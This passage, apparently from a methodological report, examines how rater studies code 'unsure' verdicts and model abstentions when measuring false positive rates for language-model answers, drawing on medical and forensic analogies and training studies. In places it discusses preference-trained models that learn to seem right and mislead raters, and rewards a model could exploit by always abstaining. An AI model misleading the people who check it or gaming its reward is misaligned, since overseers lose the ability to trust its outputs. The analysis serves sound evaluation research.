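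If a rater study used Copilot Pro's replies, excluded missing replies and counted every imperfect one as incorrect, about 40% of the "incorrect" answers would be ones Yang and colleagues' graders had found useful. Raters would probably approve many of them, so the false positive rate would partly measure how willing people are to overlook small errors.

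## How should a rater's "unsure" count?

Raters can also decline to commit. After three minutes on a long passage, a rater may still not know which option is right, and some answers make this more likely than others. A rater who reads "Possibly 1932, but check" and has no way to check can't honestly choose "correct" or "incorrect". Bad arguments have a similar effect, for instance when the evidence is irrelevant to the question.

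Researchers can count "unsure" as a rejection, leave it out, or count it as an approval. In an invented example, raters judge 100 wrong answers from a model before preference training and 100 after.

| Verdict on wrong answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 60 |
| Unsure | 30 | 5 |
| Rejected | 30 | 35 |

| Coding rule for "unsure" | False positive rate before | After | Change |
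|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 40/100 = 40% | 60/100 = 60% | +20 points |
| Excluded | 40/70 = 57.1% | 60/95 = 63.2% | +6.1 points |
| Approval | 70/100 = 70% | 65/100 = 65% | −5 points |

After training, raters reached a verdict on 25 more answers: they approved 20 more errors and rejected five more. If "unsure" counts as rejection, the 30 "unsure" verdicts before training count as errors caught. Most of those catches disappear after training, so the raters seem to get worse. If "unsure" counts as approval, those 30 verdicts count as errors missed, and the raters seem to improve.

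One way to judge between these results is to consider how the unsure raters would have answered if forced to choose. If a share *s* of them would have approved, both before and after training, the false positive rate goes from 40 + 30*s* to 60 + 5*s* per cent. It rises unless at least 80% of the unsure raters were leaning towards approval, which seems unlikely if many were unsure because the argument was poor.

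The right rule also depends on what people do with answers they doubt. "Unsure" works like a rejection if a programmer passes every doubtful program to a colleague, but like an approval if a reader in a hurry uses the answer anyway. For a headline figure, counting "unsure" as not approved fits the definition of the false positive rate, because the rater hasn't approved the answer. But the rater hasn't found an error either, so one minus that rate is not the share of errors caught. Before training, raters left 60% of the wrong answers unapproved but rejected only 30%.

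### Confidence and payment in Wen and colleagues' study

Wen and colleagues used the first of these rules, so they counted an "unsure" rating of a wrong answer as a correct judgment. The midpoint of their five-point confidence scale was labelled "I'm not sure (50% confidence)" for reading questions and "Unsure (50%)" for programs.

They also paid raters in a way that discouraged the middle option. For programs, raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 for one at 75%. "Unsure" paid $2, as did a wrong verdict at 75%, and a wrong verdict at 100% paid $1. The table shows a rater's expected earnings per program, calculated from those amounts.

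| Rater's real confidence in the verdict | Claims 100% | Claims 75% | Chooses "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming complete confidence always pays best, even for a rater who is guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most by reporting their true confidence, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as real probabilities. For reading questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and anything else $1.50. They don't say which amount "unsure" earned, but a guess would earn $2.25 on average, so "unsure" was a poor choice if it earned $1.50.

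These payments probably made the results depend less on the coding rule, because fewer raters would have chosen "unsure". But raters who would otherwise have chosen it had to guess, and some of their guesses became false positives. In the invented example, if half of the unsure raters had approved, the false positive rate would have risen from 55% to 62.5%. That is a smaller rise than under the rejection rule, because guessing raises the "before" figure more than the "after" figure. Such payments could therefore make a real increase look smaller.

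After the model's preference training, raters approved more wrong programs, mainly at 75% confidence, although 100% would have paid more. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. On reading questions, more of the additional approvals were at 100%.

This difference affects how much the coding of "unsure" could matter. The rule treats a move from 50% to 75% confidence the same as a move from 0% to 100%. An approval at 75% is one step away from "unsure", so a small change in confidence could have produced some of the new false positives on programs. An approval at 100% is harder to explain as a small change by a doubtful rater. The counts at each of the five confidence steps, for both models' wrong answers, would show how many verdicts were near the cutoff for approval.

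### When the model was trained on true correctness

The coding rule matters most in the experiment where Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being right instead of for seeming right, because the reading model's weak arguments led raters to choose "unsure". The form asked which option was right, not whether the argument was good, so a rater who found the argument useless and had no time to search the passage might reasonably have chosen "unsure" even when the model's answer was right.

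These verdicts lower the approval rate. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model gets 50 of 100 questions right before this training and 60 after. Raters approve 40 of the 50 right answers before and 42 of the 60 after, because the weak arguments leave more raters unsure. They approve 20 of the 50 wrong answers before and 17 of the 40 after. The approval rate falls from 60% to 59%, even though the model gets ten more answers right. Wen and colleagues reported a similar pattern.

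"Unsure" ratings also lower the false positive rate, which makes the comparison with preference training harder to interpret. The next counts, also invented, cover 100 wrong answers from each kind of model.

| Model | Approved | Unsure | Rejected | False positive rate, "unsure" as rejection | "Unsure" excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 63.2% |
| Trained on correctness | 42 | 35 | 23 | 42% | 64.6% |

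Raters rejected fewer errors outright from the model trained on correctness, and when they reached a verdict, they were wrong about as often as with the other model. The model trained on correctness still looks much less misleading under the rejection rule, because its poor arguments often left raters undecided about right and wrong answers alike.

The reading result is therefore weaker evidence against the flawed reward than it appears, because a model that argued badly for every answer could produce the same figures. The programming result is better evidence because raters became more confident in that task, so a surge of "unsure" verdicts is unlikely to explain why the false positive rate rose so much less.

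### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about how to count inconclusive test results. A rater's "unsure" is such a result if the rater is treated as the test and the answer key as the reference standard. David Simel and colleagues proposed the six-cell table for inconclusive results in 1987. Here is one for a rater study, using the "before" counts from the start of this section and an invented set of 100 correct answers.

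| Verdict | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 40 |
| Unsure | 10 | 30 |
| Rejected | 20 | 30 |

Keeping the middle row separate preserves information that every other rule throws away. Raters were unsure about 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, so an "unsure" was some evidence that the answer was wrong. If the two shares were equal, an "unsure" would be no evidence either way, and medical researchers would call it indeterminate.

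The nine-cell table is for studies where the reference standard can also be inconclusive. Stahlmann and colleagues credit it to Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*. Its extra column would hold partly correct programs, if the study gives them their own category. A rater who is unsure about one of those has not obviously made a mistake. Inconclusive reference results are rare in some areas of medicine, at 0.1% in the heart-scan studies that Schuetz and colleagues reviewed, but partly correct answers could easily make up a quarter of the answers in a rater study.

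Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate invalid inconclusive results from valid ones. A result is invalid if the test didn't work properly, for example because skin bacteria contaminated a urine sample. If the failure had nothing to do with the disease, doctors can often repeat the test. A result is valid if the test worked but came out between positive and negative, and repeating it should give much the same result. They would put only valid results in the six-cell table and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes.

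In a rater study, "unsure" is invalid if a fault in the study's website stopped the passage from loading or the program from running. If the program won't run because the model wrote it badly, the test is valid and the rater should reject the program. "Unsure" is also valid if the rater read everything, used the time available and still couldn't decide. Running out of time is less clear-cut, but "unsure" is valid if the time limit is meant to represent how people check answers in practice, as a limit of three or ten minutes might.

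A study of breast lumps shows how much counting inconclusive results differently can change an accuracy figure. *Fibroadenoma of the breast in a South African population* (Pillay, Cheddie and Moodley, 2018) checked two tests for a common benign lump against laboratory analysis of the lump after surgery. For one test, which examined cells drawn out with a needle, the sample was inadequate in 57 of 91 women. Of the other 34 results, 33 were right.

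| | Needle test | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among interpretable results | 33/34 = 97% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy among all 91 women | 33/91 = 36.3% | 83.5% |

Ultrasound gave a usable result for every woman, so its figure is the same in both rows. The needle test looks better than ultrasound if researchers drop the uninterpretable samples and far worse if they keep them. Pillay and colleagues kept them and suggested that the hospital could consider doing without the needle test. Their trainees didn't use ultrasound to guide the needle, which may explain why so many samples failed.

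### The intention-to-diagnose rule

Schuetz and colleagues argue for a strict rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result against the test. An inconclusive result counts as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient doesn't. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend the rule as a conservative choice that avoids overstating accuracy.

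Applied to raters, the rule would count "unsure" about a correct answer as a wrongful rejection and "unsure" about a wrong answer as a wrongful approval. In the six-cell table above, raters would wrongly reject 30% of correct answers and wrongly approve 70% of wrong ones. Wen and colleagues' rule gives the same 30% for correct answers but is lenient on wrong ones, with a false positive rate of 40%.

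The gap can be just as large in real data. Thriemer, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, recalculated the accuracy of a rapid typhoid test under different rules. In one study from the Philippines, 30% of all results were indeterminate. Among patients whose blood cultures showed no typhoid, the test was positive for 78, negative for 60 and indeterminate for 55.

| Rule for indeterminate results | False positive rate |
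|---|---|
| Negative | 78/193 = 40% |
| Excluded | 78/138 = 57% |
| Against the test | 133/193 = 69% |

These figures nearly match those for the 100 wrong answers before training, under the corresponding rules. Some of the 78 may have had typhoid after all, since blood culture finds only an estimated 40% to 70% of cases. In the other studies that Thriemer and colleagues could recalculate, few or no results were indeterminate, and the rule made no significant difference to accuracy. The rule should likewise matter little in a rater study with only a handful of "unsure" verdicts.

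Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that intention to diagnose is too harsh. They simulated studies of a test that detects 70% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, and made a tenth of the results unreadable. The rule underestimated both figures by about 12% of their true value, whereas excluding the unreadable results gave almost exactly the right answer. They assumed that a result's chance of being unreadable could depend on whether the patient was ill, but not on what the test would otherwise have shown.

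This assumption is reasonable for a contaminated sample but usually not for a rater's "unsure", because the doubt is part of the judgement. In the invented example, it implies that the 30 unsure raters would have approved 57% of the time, like those who decided. Raters put off by a poor argument would probably have approved less often. Excluding their verdicts then makes raters look easier to fool than they are, and intention to diagnose makes them look easier still.

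Shinkins and colleagues offer the more practical principle of grouping inconclusive results by what would happen to the patient next. In their example, a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, 15% of the scans gave valid but inconclusive results. Missing a cancer is dangerous, so those patients would be examined further, just like patients with a positive scan. When the inconclusive scans were counted as positive, 58% of positive results were right, compared with 99% when those scans were left out.

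If researchers exclude inconclusive results, Shinkins and colleagues want them to report the share of results that remain, known as the test yield. A rater's yield is the equivalent of a model's attempt rate. In the example at the start of this section, the yield on wrong answers rises from 70% to 95%, so readers could see that the raters had become more decisive. But Shinkins and colleagues doubt that many readers would look beyond the usual figures to an unfamiliar one.

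The cutoff between approval and rejection raises the same issue as the middle step. One study that Shinkins and colleagues describe graded knee scans on a five-point scale. The test correctly cleared between 47% and 94% of people without a torn cartilage, depending on which grades counted as positive. Wen and colleagues also use a five-point scale, so their false positive rates depend on where they set the cutoff.

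### Human examiners

Forensic science offers a closer parallel, because there the "test" is a person. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticises a study in which 86 professional examiners compared handwriting samples. In 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers, the examiners wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, which the study reported as a false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka argues that keeping the 547 inconclusive decisions in the denominator in effect counts them as correct, and that without them the rate is 114/3,166, or 3.6%. If they all counted as errors, the rate would be 17.8%.

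Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that their study doesn't count inconclusive decisions as correct either, because it leaves them out of the tally of correct conclusions. They add that they published several rates, including the one Kukucka prefers. Both sides are right about the arithmetic, since an inconclusive decision lowers both the false positive rate and the rate of correct conclusions. Readers therefore need to see both rates. "Unsure" has the same effect in Wen and colleagues' study, so readers need the share of clear rejections alongside its false positive rate.

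Some doubts could arguably count as correct, too. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes calculations in which examiners' inconclusive decisions count as correct, because they accurately reflect the examiner's uncertainty, and others in which they count as failures to reach a decision. A rater who is unsure after reading an argument that contradicts itself has judged the argument well, but has not reached a verdict on the answer, which is what the rater was asked to judge.

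### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Changing a clinic's typhoid test doesn't change which patients have typhoid. In a rater study, however, the model produces the cases, and preference training changes them in response to people's judgements, so it can remove the features that made raters hesitate. Unlike a patient, a model can also give no answer, so the case is no longer counted as wrong.

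Suppose that after training the model replies "I don't know" to the 30 questions whose wrong answers had left raters unsure, and gives the same 70 wrong answers as before to the rest. Raters give those 70 answers the same verdicts as before, approving 40 and rejecting 30. If the study excludes the model's abstentions and counts "unsure" as rejection, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 57.1%. Under intention to diagnose, which counts "unsure" about a wrong answer as a false positive, the rate falls from 70% to 57.1%. Of these rules, only excluding the "unsure" verdicts leaves the rate unchanged, but Shinkins and colleagues say that this is rarely justified in medicine.

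## How can training move these rates when raters are no easier to fool?

As in the last example, any training that changes how often a model abstains can move the false positive rate, even if raters judge the remaining answers the same way as before. A short formula gives the size and direction of this effect.

### Separating the raters from the mix

Suppose a study counts abstentions as incorrect. Its "incorrect" group then contains wrong committed answers and abstentions, and the measured false positive rate *F* is a weighted average of how often raters approve each:

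*F* = (1 − *r*)*w* + *ra*

Here *r* is the share of abstentions in the "incorrect" group, *w* is the share of wrong committed answers that raters approve, and *a* is the share of abstentions that they approve. Only *w* measures how often wrong answers get past raters.

Training can change all three. If Δ means "after minus before" and a bar marks the average of the before and after values, the change in *F* is:

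Δ*F* = (1 − r̄)Δ*w* + r̄Δ*a* + Δ*r*(ā − w̄)

This decomposition is exact because the change in any product *xy* equals x̄Δ*y* + ȳΔ*x*, and applying that rule to (1 − *r*)*w* and to *ra* gives the three terms. The first term comes from raters approving more or fewer of the wrong answers. The second comes from a change in how they treat abstentions, for instance because the question was reworded. The third is the mix effect, which depends on the change in the abstaining share and on the gap between the two approval rates.

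The mix effect is zero if the abstaining share stays the same, or if raters approve abstentions as often as wrong answers. The second condition will rarely hold in studies where raters answer "Is this correct?", because *a* is usually well below *w*. In those studies, a model that abstains less will have a higher *F*.

### Confident completion

Suppose training teaches a model to answer questions it used to decline, and all the new answers are wrong. In the invented counts below, raters approve 40% of wrong answers and no abstentions, both before and after training.

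| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong committed answers | 20 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy, abstentions as incorrect | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| False positive rate, abstentions as incorrect | 8/50 = 16% | 16/50 = 32% |
| Accuracy, abstentions excluded | 50/70 = 71.4% | 50/90 = 55.6% |
| False positive rate, abstentions excluded | 8/20 = 40% | 16/40 = 40% |

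If abstentions count as incorrect, the false positive rate doubles from 16% to 32% while accuracy stays constant. Abstentions fall from 60% to 20% of the "incorrect" group, and raters accept none of them but accept 40% of wrong answers. The mix effect is therefore −0.4 × (0 − 0.4), or 16 percentage points, which is the whole rise. If abstentions are excluded, the false positive rate stays at 40% and accuracy falls.

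If raters also approve 80% of correct answers both times, the approval rate rises from 48% to 56% and the rater error rate from 18% to 26%. Researchers would expect rising approval, flat accuracy and a much higher false positive rate from a model that had learned to mislead people. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, although abstentions are unlikely to have caused it in their study.

In the example, undetected errors rise from 8 to 16 per 100 questions, and the chance that an approved answer is wrong rises from 8/48 (17%) to 16/56 (29%). But the raters are no worse at spotting errors, so the developer would need to stop the model from guessing rather than give raters more time or better instructions.

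A mix effect can also hide an improvement. If raters became better at spotting errors, so that *w* fell from 40% to 30%, *F* would still rise from 16% to 24%. The first term of the formula would contribute −6 points and the mix effect +14. Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong both times, as Wen and colleagues did, would not remove the mix effect if "wrong" included abstentions. The same 50 questions could make up the invented "incorrect" group before and after training, with 20 of them changing from "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

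Real models can differ in almost this way. On *KGHaluBench*, 38.8% of each model's replies matched a description of the person or thing in the question, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Llama abstained on about 31% of questions and gave mismatched replies to 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and gave mismatched replies to 58.7%. If raters approved 40% of the mismatched replies and no abstentions (invented figures), *F* would be about 20% for Llama and 38% for Gemma.

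### More abstentions, and more caveats

Reversing the invented example gives a model that becomes more cautious. Over 100 questions, its wrong answers fall from 40 to 20 and its abstentions rise from 10 to 30, while its correct answers stay at 50. The false positive rate falls from 32% to 16%, so a developer could claim that training had made the model's errors easier to catch. But raters miss 8 errors instead of 16 only because the model makes half as many.

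The direction reverses if raters approve abstentions more often than wrong answers. Suppose the study asks whether each reply is good, and raters approve 60% of abstentions and 40% of wrong answers. Making the model more cautious then raises *F* from 44% to 52%, even though the model has replaced 20 wrong answers with admissions that it doesn't know.

A model can also become more cautious by adding caveats to answers that it still gives. These replies still count as committed answers, so *r* doesn't change, but *w* may, because it is an average over hedged and plain wrong answers. In an earlier invented study, raters approved 10 of 20 plain wrong answers and 2 of 10 hedged ones, which makes *w* 40%. If raters kept approving each kind at the same rate, *w* would rise to 50% if training removed every caveat and fall to 20% if training added a caveat to every answer.

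Arithmetically, the loss of caveats is another mix effect, because raters treat each kind of answer the same way throughout. But it supports a stronger conclusion than confident completion does. When a wrong answer loses its caveat, that error becomes harder to catch because the reader no longer has a warning. In confident completion, the original 20 errors stay as easy to catch as before, and the model adds 20 more. A researcher could fairly say that training removed caveats and so made errors harder to spot, but not that the model invented better evidence or that the raters became careless.

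### Evidence that tuned models answered more

The best-known evidence for a fall in abstentions comes from older models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Some were "raw" models that had only learned to continue text, while others had also been trained on instructions, human feedback or both. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the location of cities, science and the reformatting of text, each in 15 wordings. Simple programs sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, avoidant and incorrect.

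The tuned models gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell sharply. It almost disappeared in GPT-4, and the drop in the LLaMA family was smaller but still clear. Zhou and colleagues measure this change by dividing the number of incorrect replies by the number of incorrect and avoidant replies combined. They call a high value "ultracrepidarian", which means giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. This ratio is 1 − *r*, the weight on wrong answers in the formula for *F*. If raters had judged these replies in a study that counted avoidance as incorrect, the false positive rate would probably have risen with tuning, even if they had approved the same share of wrong answers throughout.

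Preference training can't explain all of this, because the tuned BLOOM models had learned from examples of many tasks, with no human feedback. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that did not respond to the question at all, while some tuned models moved towards saying that they didn't know. Part of the fall in avoidance therefore reflects models learning to respond to questions, which is hard to call a fault. The fall is still worrying because the models avoided hard questions hardly more often than easy ones.

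Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the errors. They recruited participants, mostly non-experts, through the survey platform Prolific and asked them to mark each output as correct, avoidant, incorrect or "unsure". Excluding "unsure", the three true categories and three verdicts form a table of nine cells, and the researchers point out that terms such as "false positive" don't carry over easily to such a table. They focus on the cell for incorrect answers that participants marked as correct. Evasions mistaken for correct answers fall into a different cell, so abstentions could not dilute that figure.

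Participants reliably caught errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. On harder questions, the models made more mistakes, but people did not reject more answers. Zhou and colleagues plot these results against question difficulty, which shows where people miss errors. A test of whether tuning raised *w* would have to compare people's verdicts on wrong answers from raw and tuned models.

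### Evidence that training can teach a model to abstain

In later experiments, the rates moved in the opposite direction. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models with a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). For each reply, a program looks up relevant passages from web pages, and a second language model checks whether the reply contradicts them. The reward is 0 if the second model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. A reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

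On those terms, a model could earn the full reward by never answering. The training therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The easiest way to gain reward without drifting far is to keep the correct answers and turn the likely errors into "I don't know", which is roughly what happened. The next table gives results for the larger model (8 billion parameters) on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Shares marked "about" are calculated from the published figures. The last row assumes that raters would approve 40% of wrong answers (an invented figure) and no abstentions.

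| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 20% | about 18% | about 49% | about 44% |
| Incorrect | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | about 8% | 55.2% | about 1% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when told to give a best guess | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| *F*, abstentions as incorrect | 36% | 13% | 39% | 20% |

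When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before, so training had taught it which questions to skip without reducing its ability to answer. A rater study that counted abstentions as incorrect would still show the false positive rate on PopQA falling by almost two thirds, even though the raters had not changed. The best-guess row also shows that the same trained model abstains on more than half the questions or on none, depending on the prompt.

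The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers". These are percentage points, as are Wen and colleagues' headline figures. The relative reductions are larger, about 62% and 43%.

In long replies, a model can also leave out a doubtful claim. When Chen and colleagues asked for short biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims per biography therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This is a great improvement, but it could make the false positive rate rise. Suppose a biography counts as incorrect if it contains any false claim, a rater has a 10% chance of noticing each one, and the rater rejects the biography after noticing any of them. These assumptions are invented. The chance of missing every error is:

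before: 0.9²¹ = 11%

after: 0.9⁵ = 59%

Raters are equally good at spotting each false claim in both sets of biographies, but they approve about five times as many of the faulty biographies in one set because it has far fewer errors to find. Both sets are still classed as "incorrect". Excluding abstentions would not remove the rise, because there are none.

### One model, several rewards

These studies used different models, so other differences could account for some of the contrast. Training the same model with several rewards is a cleaner test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and only the reward for abstaining varied.

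The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. An answer with probability *q* of being right has an average reward of 2*q* − 1, so answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when *q* is greater than (1 + reward for abstaining)/2. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-4B, with *F* again calculated from invented approval rates of 40% for wrong answers and zero for abstentions.

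| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" | *F*, abstentions as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 40% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 8% |

At −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing right among four options, so the model can never do better by abstaining. After training, it never abstained. At 0.3, it abstained on 41% of questions. Changing this one number in the reward therefore moves *F* from 40% to 8% with the same raters, questions and starting model. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is too large and regular to be due to chance.

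The second model, Granite-3.3-2B, reacted far more strongly. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, it abstained on 78% of questions, and with 0.3 it abstained on all of them. In that second case, a study that counted abstentions as incorrect would find that raters approved no incorrect answers, a false positive rate of 0%, while one that excluded them would have no answers left from which to calculate a rate.

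A reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems before training, and to none after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on medical questions with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". After further training with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems.

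*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can start abstaining on nearly everything. The training method it studied samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For example, if a hard question gets five wrong answers scoring −1 each and three abstentions scoring 0, the average is −0.625, so all three abstentions score above average and become more likely. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions far outnumber groups that contain both a correct answer and an abstention, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find out what it could get right. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the group gives the model no training signal.

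Their own method rewards an abstention only if none of the sampled replies is correct, and penalises it otherwise. In its first stage, part of the training rewards only correct answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B to compare the method with simpler rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last two columns use the same invented approval rates as before.

| Reward | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect | *F*, abstentions as incorrect | Undetected errors per 100 questions |
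|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 36% | 22 |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 40% | 17 |
| 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 7% | 5 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 12% | 7 |

In the second row, the model stopped abstaining, so *F* rises from 36% to 40%. Unlike in confident completion, it also got many more questions right, so undetected errors fall from 22 to 17. A higher false positive rate can therefore accompany less harm. The model in the third row has the lowest *F* and the fewest undetected errors, but it answers fewer questions correctly than the original did.

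Gao and colleagues call the reward in the second row "binary", and it drove abstention to zero. Chen and colleagues use the same name for a reward that drove abstention up. Both rewards use only the values 0 and 1, but "I don't know" earns 0 under Gao's and 1 under Chen's.

Newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the question or the user. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a refusal reward that is larger for questions the agent is less likely to answer correctly. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user chooses a risk score *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, the rule above sets the threshold for answering at *t*. A rater study of such a model could get a different *F* for each value of *t*.

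### Why ordinary training may favour guessing

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose the reward for abstaining. In ordinary development, it is often a by-product of how people grade and compare models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual grading favours guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, while even an unlikely guess might earn 1.

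Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair reply containing some false statements. A developer who picks the model with the best benchmark scores would tend to pick one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is SimpleQA's penalty score with the scoring terms disclosed. At a threshold of 75%, the formula deducts 3 points for a wrong answer (the paper's list of examples gives 2). They add that without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone, because wrong answers harm some users more than others.

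The argument is strongest where a developer uses such a score directly as the reward. Gao and colleagues did this, and abstention vanished early in training. The argument is weaker for preference training, where the reward comes from people or a model of their judgements. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that human feedback has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions. In preference training, the effect depends on how people rate an abstention compared with a wrong answer they have not recognised as wrong.

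In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of fault, and another group rated their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded for attempting requests it used to refuse, even at the risk of getting facts wrong.

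In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority. They compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotation of a subset of the texts. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

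This experiment also had a coding problem. The instruction to write cautiously was meant to change only the tone, but it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions.

Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show whether assertiveness raises scores, because good answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had a lot of preference training, was more assertive than other models of the same quality. The researchers call this result preliminary, and that model does differ from the others in many ways besides its training. But the finding about missed errors agrees with Kim and colleagues' later experiment on hedges.

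Preference training may therefore both reduce abstentions and make wrong answers sound more confident, because raters tend to mark down refusals and caution. A rater study would then combine a mix effect and a real loss of detection in a single number. Suppose that in the confident-completion example raters also approved 50% of wrong answers after training, up from 40%. The false positive rate with abstentions counted as incorrect would rise from 16% to 40%. Of those 24 points, 6 would come from errors becoming harder to catch and 18 from the model abstaining less.

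## How reliably can graders tell the categories apart?

Researchers can separate missed errors from a change in abstentions only if the grader categorizes each reply correctly. Most of the benchmarks described so far use a language model with written instructions as the grader, and those instructions differ from one benchmark to another.

### The same replies under five rules

Wei and colleagues' instructions for SimpleQA let graders mark a reply "not attempted" only if nothing in it contradicts the answer key. Later researchers have changed this rule in different ways. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, also marks a list of possible answers "not attempted" unless the reply settles on one of them. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to store new information in a model, counts incomplete answers as incorrect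 and very vague ones as not attempted. Yeh and colleagues count even a random guess as an attempt and tell the grader to ignore tone, because they measure confidence separately.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests whether models abstain when the prompt includes the scoring rule for wrong answers. The main grader is a language model, which Moon checks against a keyword program. The program codes a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unknown". Otherwise it codes the reply as correct if the answer key appears anywhere in it, and as wrong if not.

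All five rules give the same result for "I don't know", and all count "Malia" alone as a wrong answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The table shows replies for which the rules give different results. The first four answer the question about Obama's children, and the last answers a question about a paper with 120,000 citations. Some replies are slightly shortened.

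| Reply | Wei and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues | Moon's keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Not attempted |
| "Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Probably incorrect | Probably correct | Correct |
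| "He has two children. One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect | Probably incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know their names, but he has three children" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Unclear | Probably not attempted | Not attempted |
| "Around 100,000" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

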